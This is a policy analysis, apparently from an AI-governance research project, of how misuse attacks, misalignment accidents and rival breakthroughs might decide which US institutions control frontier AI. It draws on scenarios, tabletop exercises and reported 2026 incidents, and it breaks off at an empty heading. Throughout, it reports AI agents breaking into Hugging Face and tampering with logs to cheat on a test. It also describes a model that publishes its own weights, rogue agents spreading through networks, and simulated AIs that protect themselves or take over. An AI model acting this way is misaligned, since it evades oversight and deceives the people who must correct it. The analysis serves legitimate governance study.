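The comparison is imperfect, however, because the follow-up also assumes a somewhat more competent government, slightly easier safety problems and a more defiant Agent-4. Agent-4 publishes its own weights, and more than a dozen countries start to use it. To hold its closest allies together, Washington gives them seats on the committee with votes on a few major decisions. This spreads some control abroad, whereas the other incident concentrates it within the United States.

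### Forecasts of nationalization

Two works from 2024 predicted that the government would go further than a joint committee. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the source of the Manhattan Project prediction, forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It argued that officials would start one even without a disaster, because they would grow alarmed as models improved and conclude that no start-up could safely handle AI far beyond human ability or protect it from Chinese spies.

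*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) links nationalization to a specific warning. In its first scenario, a model speeds up its company's AI research tenfold. Tests suggest the model will soon be able to deceive the people overseeing it, and perhaps hack out of the company's secure systems. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but managers refuse because a less careful competitor might overtake them.

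Wasil and colleagues advise the government to halt development, secure the weights and gather experts within 48 hours of detecting such signs. They also predict, in what they label as speculation, that the United States would likely nationalize AI development and seek an agreement with other important countries, especially China. They expect the president and senior national security advisers to make the decision, so the executive branch would initially be in control, even if soldiers later guard the building.

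Their other scenarios involve different institutions. To stop a foreign state from stealing weights, they suggest a secure national laboratory, with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies possibly responsible for security. To stop people from building biological weapons with an open-weight model, they suggest restrictions on publishing weights, which would leave development with the companies. These differences fit the hypothesis that the type of incident affects who gains control. However, most of these proposals are meant to prevent an incident, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after one.

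Neither forecast of nationalization has come true yet, although Aschenbrenner's dates leave another year or two. The US government has instead used early access, export controls and voluntary commitments. It no longer has the Biden-era reporting rules, one of the warning systems that Wasil and colleagues hoped to build on.

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 were a real but small-scale loss of control, and OpenAI kept control of its models afterwards. This is some evidence against the idea that any such accident leads to nationalization. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen with a system that is rapidly improving itself and may be about to escape for good.

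Events have also differed from those in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the Pentagon to begin quietly contracting with one dominant company in late 2026, but several leading companies are close together, and the Pentagon has blacklisted one of them. The real government also intervened sooner, forcing two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, when the fictional government is still leaving OpenBrain almost entirely alone.

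### A malfunction that stops development

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, describes eight futures. It sorts them by whether one actor or several lead AGI development, and by who benefits: the United States, its adversaries, neither side, or nobody because development stops. Most of the eight are therefore about which country gains power, not which office or company within it. In one, "The AGI Coup", a single actor leads development and both the United States and its adversaries lose power.

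Two of the eight scenarios end with AI development halted. In one, a single actor is far ahead and a war stops development. In the other, "The Corked Bottle", several actors are competing and the world halts development after a large-scale AI malfunction, according to a summary on geopolitic.ro (2025).

During a halt, somebody still has to define a forbidden training run and check that no one starts one. Control over training becomes more dispersed than it was before the malfunction if several governments share that work, and more concentrated if one powerful government imposes the halt on everyone else. Someone would also still have to decide who may use existing models.

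### The outcomes side by side

| Scenario | Incident | Where blame falls | Who ends up in control | Main steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Leaked memo about a misaligned model | OpenBrain and its model | A joint committee, then the AI | Wider contract, vote to continue, growing reliance on the AI |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | The same leak | OpenBrain and its model | A national champion under officials and executives | Vote to slow down, lost lead, transfer of rivals' computing power |
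| Follow-up scenario, spring | Four hospital deaths | NeuroMorph and its model | The companies, under new rules | Federal overseers, a law giving the Energy Department weights to test |
| Follow-up scenario, autumn | Leaked memo, then a Chinese lead | OpenBrain and its model | A different national champion, under a joint committee | Official tests, shutdown order, transfer of OpenBrain's computing power |
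| Aschenbrenner | None needed | Nobody in particular | A government-led project | Growing alarm among officials |
| Wasil and colleagues, first scenario | Signs of runaway AI progress | The developer and the race it is in | The president, through a nationalized project | Halt, secured weights, nationalization, diplomacy |
| Pavel and colleagues, "The Corked Bottle" | Large malfunction | The AI system | Unclear, since development stops | Halt by several actors |

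None of the incidents in the table is a misuse attack. Wasil and colleagues consider one but concentrate on preventing it. The scenarios are therefore little help in judging whether a terrorist attack would favour the military over civilian departments.

### Whether the incident changes who is in charge

In *AI 2027*, the same people would probably have gained control even if the memo had not leaked. The White House already had a contract with OpenBrain, staff inside the company and a plan for combining the industry, and it was growing nervous before the memo appeared. Without the leak, it would probably have increased its control more slowly and with less publicity.

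Fear of China is the immediate trigger for the merger of the American projects. The leak contributes indirectly, by creating pressure on OpenBrain to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues include the leak in both endings, but the merger happens only in the one where OpenBrain slows down and loses its lead.

The hospital deaths in the follow-up mostly speed up changes that were already under way. Congress had been debating its bill for a long time, and military and intelligence staff had joined the companies' security teams after an earlier theft of weights. The evidence against Agent-4 has a larger effect. Competition with China would probably have pushed the government towards a single project anyway, but without that evidence the government would have had little reason to take computing power away from the leading company.

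The incident matters most in the scenario from Wasil and colleagues. Officials there initially treat runaway AI progress as a low priority, and Congress has taken no major action, so it takes warning signs to change their minds. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, steady progress is enough to persuade officials without an incident. "The Corked Bottle" cannot show how much an incident matters, because Pavel and colleagues first identified the most important outcomes and then wrote a story to illustrate each one. The story about a halt therefore needed something serious enough to cause it.

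Together, the scenarios suggest that an incident has more influence on which company survives and how openly the government acts than on whether the government gains power. This pattern may reflect how politics works, the writers' prior beliefs, or both.

### How much weight the scenarios can bear

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is possible, give critics specific claims to criticize, and suggest what to watch for. If *AI 2027* is broadly right, for instance, readers should expect government staff to join companies' security teams well before any joint committee forms, and officials to draft plans to consolidate the industry before they need them.

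A scenario cannot show how likely its sequence of events is. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 17% chance of happening, even though every step looks reasonable. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. A broad claim, such as "the White House gains influence over the leading company", therefore deserves more credence than a claim that a particular committee will take charge.

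Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of their work as guesswork and think progress in 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower than they depict. Wasil and colleagues call their scenarios illustrative. Pavel and colleagues say theirs are not predictions, and they chose futures with large effects over those that seemed most probable. The table is therefore not evidence that a national champion is more likely than a halt, even though more of its rows end that way.

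Agreement between the scenarios is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the authors draw on one another. Kokotajlo contributed to both stories about OpenBrain. Corin Katzke co-wrote both the emergency preparedness paper and *Soft Nationalization*. Pavel and colleagues cite *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as earlier scenarios, and Kokotajlo and colleagues link to Aschenbrenner's essay. The RAND team interviewed 26 people, including former policymakers, but most were AI experts. The team warns that its scenarios may therefore emphasize technical matters over other influences, which is a serious limitation for a question about presidents, departments and courts.

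Most of the scenarios also share three assumptions: AI will automate much of AI research, progress will then become extremely fast, and the United States will be racing China. Each assumption favours the president. Rapid progress leaves Congress and the courts little time to act, and a race gives national security officials a reason to keep work secret and concentrate computing power in one project. The AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises while developing its story, but players who start from the same assumptions may well reach similar conclusions. With slower progress, the same leaked memo could instead lead to a year of hearings, several lawsuits and a new law, and the White House would have to share control with Congress.

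## How attribution of an incident decides which institution leads

In most of the written scenarios, officials know whose AI caused the incident. RAND withheld that information from the players in its Robot Insurgency exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour exercise, held from spring 2025 onward with different players each time. The players acted as the National Security Council's principals, the senior officials who advise the president in an emergency, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. Only one group consisted entirely of officials.

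In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and started to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

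Before the players knew who was responsible, their advice depended on whom they suspected. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the players had to commit to a guess about the culprit.

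They also looked for measures worth taking whoever was to blame:

- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Isolating a data centre can halt the models that run there. Officials might therefore take over a company's power to halt a system before they know whether the company did anything wrong.

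### From a culprit to an institution

Participants in the exercises were not asked who should control AI companies, so any link between blame and control is inferred from which institutions would have to carry out each response.

| Suspected culprit | What players favoured | Who would probably lead (inferred) | What AI companies might face (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | An assertive response to an act of war | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Orders to serve the military first |
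| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | The FBI, diplomats and intelligence agencies | Stricter vetting of customers |
| A rogue AI | A joint lockdown of networks with China | The White House, with civilian cyberdefence staff and AI experts | Shutdown orders and demands to inspect models |

The last row is the least certain. Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, every group wanted to attack it, with proposals ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The armed forces would have to supply the more extreme options, so blaming an AI would not necessarily keep the military out. In every run, some players also wanted a plan to continue AI research during the crisis, because they expected to need AI for defence. That would be a reason to keep the developers working, whoever supervised them.

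The design of the exercises also favoured the executive branch. Players represented the president's security advisers and discussed options that their fictional staffs had prepared. Nobody played a judge, a committee chair in Congress or the head of an AI company, so the exercises could not show any of them gaining power.

### Who holds the evidence

Investigators of an AI incident have to establish which model acted, whether anyone was directing it, and whether that person intended the harm. The evidence is usually spread among several organizations. The victim's network logs show what the attacker did, and a cloud company knows which customer rented the computers. The developer may have the user's account details, the instructions the model received, and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Those records are the best evidence of whether a person asked for the attack. If the attacker ran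 an open-weight or stolen model on private computers, the developer would not have these records, and investigators would depend more on ordinary forensics and spying.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much can depend on the developer. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked the work because the logs contained attack code. The team used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

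On 21 July, 12 days after the attack began, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Public attribution took that long even though the victim had good logs and the developer cooperated. RAND's players received an attribution after a week, in a far larger crisis. The Decoder reported that OpenAI needed at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realize that its models were the attackers. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, which had a complaint about an unknown attacker while OpenAI held the records that could identify it.

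OpenAI also had considerable influence over who checked its account. It brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its findings, and arranged for two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore did not cover the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers had seen in May. TechSpot reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company in September about restrictions on the independent investigators.

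Other members of Congress also had trouble getting information. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, complained that OpenAI had not released the logs requested in an earlier letter. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, accused the company of leaving important details out of its technical report, according to CyberScoop. Hawley could do more than send a letter because he chairs the disaster-management subcommittee that opened an investigation, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

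RAND's players had expected the government to depend on network owners for information about a rogue AI's behaviour. Many also pointed out that most AI talent is in the private sector, so officials might need the laboratories' help to analyse a model. A developer could then be both the government's main technical adviser and its main suspect. If a customer had misused the model, helping would probably improve the developer's standing with officials. If the model had acted by itself, officials' dependence on the developer would give them a reason to demand permanent access to its records.

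### The lead agencies under US rules

The basic division of labour in a serious cyber incident comes from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), or PPD-41. It names three lead agencies:

- The FBI leads "threat response", which includes gathering evidence, identifying the attacker and finding ways to disrupt it.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads "asset response", which means helping victims repair their systems and warning others at risk. Its cyberdefence agency, CISA, now does this work.
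- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

PPD-41 assigns these roles by task, so the FBI leads the investigation whether the suspect is a gang or a foreign state. Attribution would therefore not change the formal lead in the first days. A coordination group brings the agencies together, but each keeps its own legal powers. Major policy choices go to the National Security Council, which the president chairs. The culprit's identity would matter most there, because the council chooses between responses as different as sanctions, arrests and military action.

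The directive could cover a misalignment accident. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, data or the infrastructure they control, and does not require a human attacker. But it gives no agency new power to seize a developer's logs or shut down a model. Under the directive, responders must also protect companies' sensitive information as far as the law permits. Without the developer's consent, investigators would need a warrant, a subpoena or other legal authority.

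PPD-41 still appears to be in force, although its future is uncertain. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), a draft update, was still based on it. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited four unnamed people who said the White House planned to re-examine the directive. The administration does not seem to have announced a replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded two older directives, but those dealt with the security of the government's own military and intelligence systems.

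Newer policies make it more important whether an incident is blamed on a state or a criminal group. The administration's March 2026 cyber strategy allows law-enforcement and military responses to both hostile states and international criminal groups, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In August, Trump signed a memorandum that lets selected companies conduct cyber operations against some of those groups under federal direction. The Justice and Homeland Security departments lead the programme (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*), so blaming a foreign criminal group would allow a response run by civilian departments. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings that the programme could lead to mistaken attribution and escalation. A model acting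 by itself is neither a state nor a criminal group, so these categories don't settle who should lead if one causes an incident.

### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

The SolarWinds cyberattack offers a rough test of whether blame determines who gains authority. In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose network software many federal agencies used. On 13 December, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software. Three days later, the FBI, CISA and the national intelligence office announced a coordination group under PPD-41. Officials said on 5 January 2021 that the hackers were probably Russian, and on 15 April the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and announced sanctions.

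At home, civilian institutions gained more than the Pentagon, which is not what we would expect if foreign blame favoured the military. A White House official coordinated the response, and in March Congress gave CISA an extra $650 million. An executive order in May set new security requirements for software that the government buys. In January, CISA also received legal power to hunt for intruders on other civilian agencies' networks without those agencies' permission, but lawmakers had largely drafted that measure before the hack came to light. The order to disconnect the software came before officials had publicly blamed anyone, much like the measures RAND's players would have taken whoever was responsible.

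Attribution was much faster after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the east coast. The company shut down its pipeline on 7 May 2021, and three days later the FBI blamed a criminal group called DarkSide. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, which helps investigators. The Justice Department later recovered part of the ransom.

A different agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, made the largest lasting gain in power over companies. It had relied on voluntary guidance, but before the end of May it ordered major operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. The armed forces also became involved, despite the criminal label. In December 2021, General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, acknowledged that the military had acted against ransomware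 groups.

In both cases, the culprit's identity influenced how the United States responded to the attacker, such as by sanctioning Russia and pursuing DarkSide's money. New authority over American companies depended more on where the weakness was. The government set new conditions for software suppliers after an attack through software, and new rules for pipeline operators after a pipeline closed.

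If the same pattern held for AI, a developer whose model took part in an attack should expect new duties even if officials blamed a foreign government. But the comparison is far from exact, because neither SolarWinds nor Colonial made a product that attacked someone by itself. A developer at fault might lose much more than they did.

### When the first answer is wrong

On 11 March 2004, three days before a national election, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. José María Aznar's government blamed ETA, a Basque separatist group, within hours. The UN Security Council passed a resolution that day naming ETA as the attacker. But police had found a van containing detonators and a tape of Koranic verses, and on 13 March they arrested suspects with links to Islamist extremists. Voters removed Aznar's party from office the next day.

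The new government set up a national centre to coordinate counterterrorism, and parliament held an inquiry. In 2007 a court convicted 21 people and found no evidence that ETA was involved. The main suspicion had shifted within two days, but the verdict took more than three and a half years. Madrid is weak evidence that a mistaken attribution disperses control, because executive power passed to another party and the executive's security role grew. It is better evidence of how quickly other institutions may adopt a government's first answer. It is also unclear how far voters were punishing the false attribution, because many already opposed Spain's part in the Iraq war.

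Aznar's government had a political interest in blaming ETA because its party was known for a hard line against Basque terrorism, while an Islamist attack would remind voters of its support for the Iraq war. American officials disagreed in public about who was behind the SolarWinds hack. In December 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia, and a day later President Trump suggested it might have been China.

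AI incidents would create similar incentives. A president who wants to use emergency economic powers has a reason to emphasize a foreign threat, since the law requires one. A developer would rather blame a thief or a malicious customer than its own testing. An agency running the model would prefer to blame the company that built it. China might blame an escaped AI for its own attack, because RAND's players would respond to a rogue AI by asking for Chinese cooperation. Companies with commercial interests can also be the first to raise an alarm, as Amazon reportedly did over Fable 5.

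OpenAI is an exception, since it publicly blamed its own models. But Hugging Face had the logs and had already reported the attack, so keeping quiet would have been risky. A developer would face less pressure to confess if the damage stayed inside its own systems. The records may also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to cheat on their test.

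Mistakes in attribution matter because governments can act before they establish who was responsible. The Commerce Department can issue an export control letter within hours, whereas official attribution took three days for the Colonial Pipeline attack and four months for the SolarWinds breach. An early guess could decide which agency takes charge, and that agency might keep the role even if investigators later reach a different conclusion.

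### Proposals for independent investigation

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour, with broad access to the evidence. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked Congress to investigate the incident and strengthen federal oversight.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before any incident, developers write a structured argument that a model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened this argument, including a near miss, would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then examine the model and relevant documents, and require every relevant developer to fix the problem.

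Ortega's plan would make officials less dependent on what a company chooses to reveal. However, it covers only models that the public can already use, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's internal test. The power to require fixes would also give the investigating agency some control over frontier AI. In American aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes the rules. An investigator with no rules of its own to defend can more easily conclude that the regulator was at fault.

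An investigative body inside the executive branch may not last. The executive order that followed SolarWinds created a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and outside experts to study major incidents, but the board could not compel companies to give evidence. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were examining Chinese hacks of American telephone companies. A body created by Congress would be harder for a president to remove, particularly if it could demand evidence from government agencies as well as companies.

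Which agency receives the first report also matters. If a developer had to notify the FBI, the bureau would arrive at the first White House meeting with the best account of what happened. If the developer had to report to CISA or the Commerce Department instead, officials there would have that advantage. *New FBI cyber strategy promises increase in adversary disruptions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the FBI is already trying to persuade companies to share more information with it.

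## Crisis exercises comparing misuse attacks, accidents and rival breakthroughs

Once officials know who caused an incident, they also know roughly what type it was. A natural hypothesis is that each type calls for a different remedy, and that whichever institution can supply it gains control of frontier AI.

| Incident | Obvious remedy | Who should gain, if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
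| Misuse attack | Restrict access to the model and pursue the attackers | Intelligence and police agencies |
| Misalignment accident | Inspect the developer or halt its work | A technical regulator, or nobody during a pause, while any would-be national champion loses favour |
| A rival's breakthrough | Speed up development at home | A national champion or a military project |

The reasoning depends on who is at fault. In a misuse attack, the model does what its user asks, so officials pursue the user and try to keep similar people from accessing the model. In a misalignment accident, the model itself fails, and a government would find it awkward to give its developer more power soon afterward. Nobody at home is to blame for a rival's breakthrough, so the leading domestic company looks like an asset that deserves support.

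Tabletop exercises, in which players act as officials and discuss an invented crisis, offer a rough test of who would take control. Many of the relevant ones belong to RAND's "Day After" series, which includes Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and seven other scenarios. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs in a year and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of runs in the hundreds. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, so the published findings focus on what players wanted to do and what they lacked. Readers mostly have to infer from those findings who would gain control.

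### Misuse attacks

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of the misuse hypothesis, a set of ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The underlying problem is still misuse, because people had used AI to create the virus.

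The hypothesis treats restricting models and pursuing attackers as parts of one response. Players in Viral Uplift saw them as alternatives, and their advice depended partly on which they thought would achieve more. The choice affects who controls AI. If the government restricts a model, an official takes over decisions about release or access, and that official could easily work in a civilian department. If it pursues particular groups instead, intelligence and police agencies get more work and perhaps more money, but AI companies may keep every decision they had before.

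Players also had to judge whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely. Their answer probably affects what they would try to control. Agencies can watch a limited number of laboratories and people if a model mostly saves time for trained virologists. But if it lets novices make a weapon, there are too many possible attackers to watch, and it becomes easier to control the model. Two misuse attacks with the same death toll could therefore strengthen different institutions, depending on how much help officials believe the model gave.

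Players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. Health agencies would probably run much of this work, and it wouldn't give anyone power over AI companies. Players also proposed monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work. These proposals fit the hypothesis better. Viral Uplift suggests that intelligence agencies would gain a larger role after a misuse attack, but not necessarily control of frontier AI.

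*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe organized them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers responding to a misuse attack. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

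Although criminals had carried out the attacks, much of the discussion was about the developer. Ministers who acted against it would have had to admit that their policy had failed and accept the political and economic harm of acting against a strategic asset. They also had no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks, so they had to rely on assessments that the developer volunteered and might have slanted in its own favour.

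A serious incident may not simply discredit a national champion. Public money gave the ministers a reason to protect the company as well as to be angry with it. Such funding could also give a government more leverage. Shamir and colleagues suggest using funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. A government would do better to write such conditions into a grant before a crisis, when the company still wants the money, than to demand them during one, when the government depends on the company's engineers.

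In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appeared with equivalent capabilities and few safety restrictions. Ministers could still press the champion to limit its model, but this would achieve much less because the criminals could switch to a model that nobody could withdraw. Players' ideas for protecting critical infrastructure included limiting who could use the model and running mock attacks to find weak points. A government in that position might come to value its champion more, since defenders would want a strong model of their own, although Shamir and colleagues do not report players taking this view.

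The ministers also debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. Criminal attacks can grow gradually, with no obvious day to declare an emergency. A slow misuse campaign may therefore leave companies in charge for longer than a single spectacular attack would, because no one invokes the emergency powers.

A rival state can also carry out a misuse attack. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House committees played the US government in a simulated 2027 Taiwan crisis. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, freight railways and the AI software that manages logistics.

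The agent first focused on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. It later moved to logistics software that the American side had left undefended and corrupted the information that planners used. CSIS made recommendations to existing bodies. It wants Congress to fund more exercises and renew laws on sharing threat information, and CISA and the Department of War to map the commercial software that military mobilization depends on.

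Under these proposals, the military would get a closer view of civilian logistics companies, but authority over training and releasing frontier models would not change. The game's rules encouraged that result, because they gave players defences to allocate but no AI developer to regulate. The game still shows that an attack can use AI without leading officials to ask who should control AI.

### Accidents

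In Robot Insurgency, the main RAND exercise on a misalignment accident, players wanted to inspect and shut down rogue systems but thought they might need AI companies' help. The hypothesis is that such an accident favours a technical regulator. In the United States, however, no federal regulator has a general power to inspect frontier models or stop their development. Congress would have to create one, and existing agencies would handle the crisis in the meantime.

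An exercise held in Washington in April 2025 suggests which agencies those might be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and then a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. Players represented parts of the national security system, including the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments.

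The scenario moved from a suspected accident towards a foreign attack and a rival's breakthrough, while players still could not verify their information. This weakens any theory that the type of incident determines which institution takes control, because the agencies that respond to the first explanation may still be in charge when a second replaces it. Peter Huang, a participant, said that no plan or manual existed for any of these contingencies.

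The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a real accident, although it did not involve a frontier AI model. On 19 July the security company sent customers an update that made its software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. The error crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and emergency call lines failed in several American states. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

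The government gained almost no authority. CISA passed on repair instructions and warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion. A CrowdStrike vice president apologized to a House subcommittee in September. The Transportation Department investigated Delta Air Lines, which had recovered more slowly than its competitors, and Delta sued CrowdStrike. No agency gained the power to approve updates to security software, and CrowdStrike kept most of its customers.

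Some authority moved between private companies. CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages and gave customers more say over when to install it. Microsoft began changing Windows so that security products could run without access to the core of the operating system. That may make crashes less likely, but it also gives Microsoft more influence over products that compete with its own.

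After the Colonial Pipeline attack, by contrast, the TSA imposed new duties on pipeline operators within weeks. An attacker may make government action easier to justify, but the TSA also had existing authority it had not fully used, whereas no agency had similar authority over security software. So after an accident, an existing regulator with unused powers may gain more than a better-suited regulator that Congress has yet to create.

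The CrowdStrike outage is probably a poor guide to a severe misalignment accident. The company found the cause within hours, outsiders could check its explanation, and the faulty file was not going to cause new kinds of harm. A developer whose model had deceived its engineers could not offer the same reassurance. The outage is better evidence about milder accidents, which are likely to be more common and may lead only to an apology, a lawsuit and new testing procedures.

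### A rival's breakthrough

Exercises about a rival's breakthrough give the hypothesis more support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of one such exercise. The players, acting as advisers to the president, learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked the government for direct support.

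Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Such measures could create a national champion, especially capital and classified data, which can go to a single company, while looser energy rules can help every American developer. In this scenario, one company was already asking for such support.

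The idea of a military project received less support. Players emphasized a framework for cooperation between the government and private developers, which assumes that the companies keep doing the work. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. That would probably favour the White House, since other departments and Congress exert much of their influence through those procedures.

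Players who heard the same news disagreed about how to respond. Those more afraid of falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or accelerate America's. Those more afraid of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players' existing beliefs therefore mattered more than the type of incident, at least in deciding whether to race. A forecaster might learn more from what the president's advisers think about AI risk than from classifying the incident.

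Predd and colleagues also found that players needed to judge whether the technical claims were true. A company that announces AGI while asking for public money has a reason to exaggerate. If officials cannot check the claim, the company could become a national champion based only on its own announcement.

In Two Moonshots, China has only a plan and the American company claims the success, so the exercise doesn't quite test a rival's breakthrough. A board game called Intelligence Rising covers more of the race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game typically has four teams, representing governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).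 A full game lasts four to five hours.

In these games, cooperation usually required a government to impose it, through nationalization or a public-private partnership. Partnerships were easier to arrange in the United States, and true nationalization was easier in China. American and Chinese companies tended to side with their own governments. These results fit the view in Two Moonshots that Washington would probably work through companies instead of replacing them.

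In the game, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Like close competition among real companies, this counts against a single lasting champion. Close races also sometimes led sides that were falling behind to use military action to stop the leader from deploying its system. Axios reports that the game's developers have seen this danger rise over time.

Under the hypothesis, a rival's breakthrough would put the military in charge of a domestic AI project. In Intelligence Rising, armed force was instead used to stop someone else's project. A defence ministry could therefore become central to an AI crisis without deciding what its own country's companies train or release.

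Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that in the game, American companies and leaders often clashed over AI in autonomous weapons but then reached agreements over policy or resources. When Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over autonomous weapons in February 2026, the dispute instead led to a blacklisting and two court cases. Players who must finish a game in an afternoon may compromise more readily than institutions that have lawyers and can spend years on a dispute.

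### Playing the AI as well

The AI Futures Project runs an exercise in which one player acts as the AI. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people, including players in the roles of the American president and a chief of staff. One man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

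Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI. A dice roll set its values because the organizers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The resulting system was not evil but would put protecting itself ahead of doing right by humanity. Rolling dice is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty, but because chance decided whether the other players faced a misalignment problem at all, one session provides little evidence about which outcome is likely.

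Other versions of the exercise change which government is careful and competent. When the American president took the dangers very seriously, the United States led an agreement to pause AI development, and humans easily kept control. When China was the careful and competent government and the Americans behaved as the organizers expect them to, the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and international influence, so it had little to offer an American government that did not want a deal.

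The version with a careful China also included a power struggle inside an American AI company. Physical control of the computers became important, as did who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it handles a request. If models do much of a company's work, whoever writes those instructions may have more practical control than the person with legal authority. An official who takes over the company's board would then also need to take control of its computers.

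### What exercises can show

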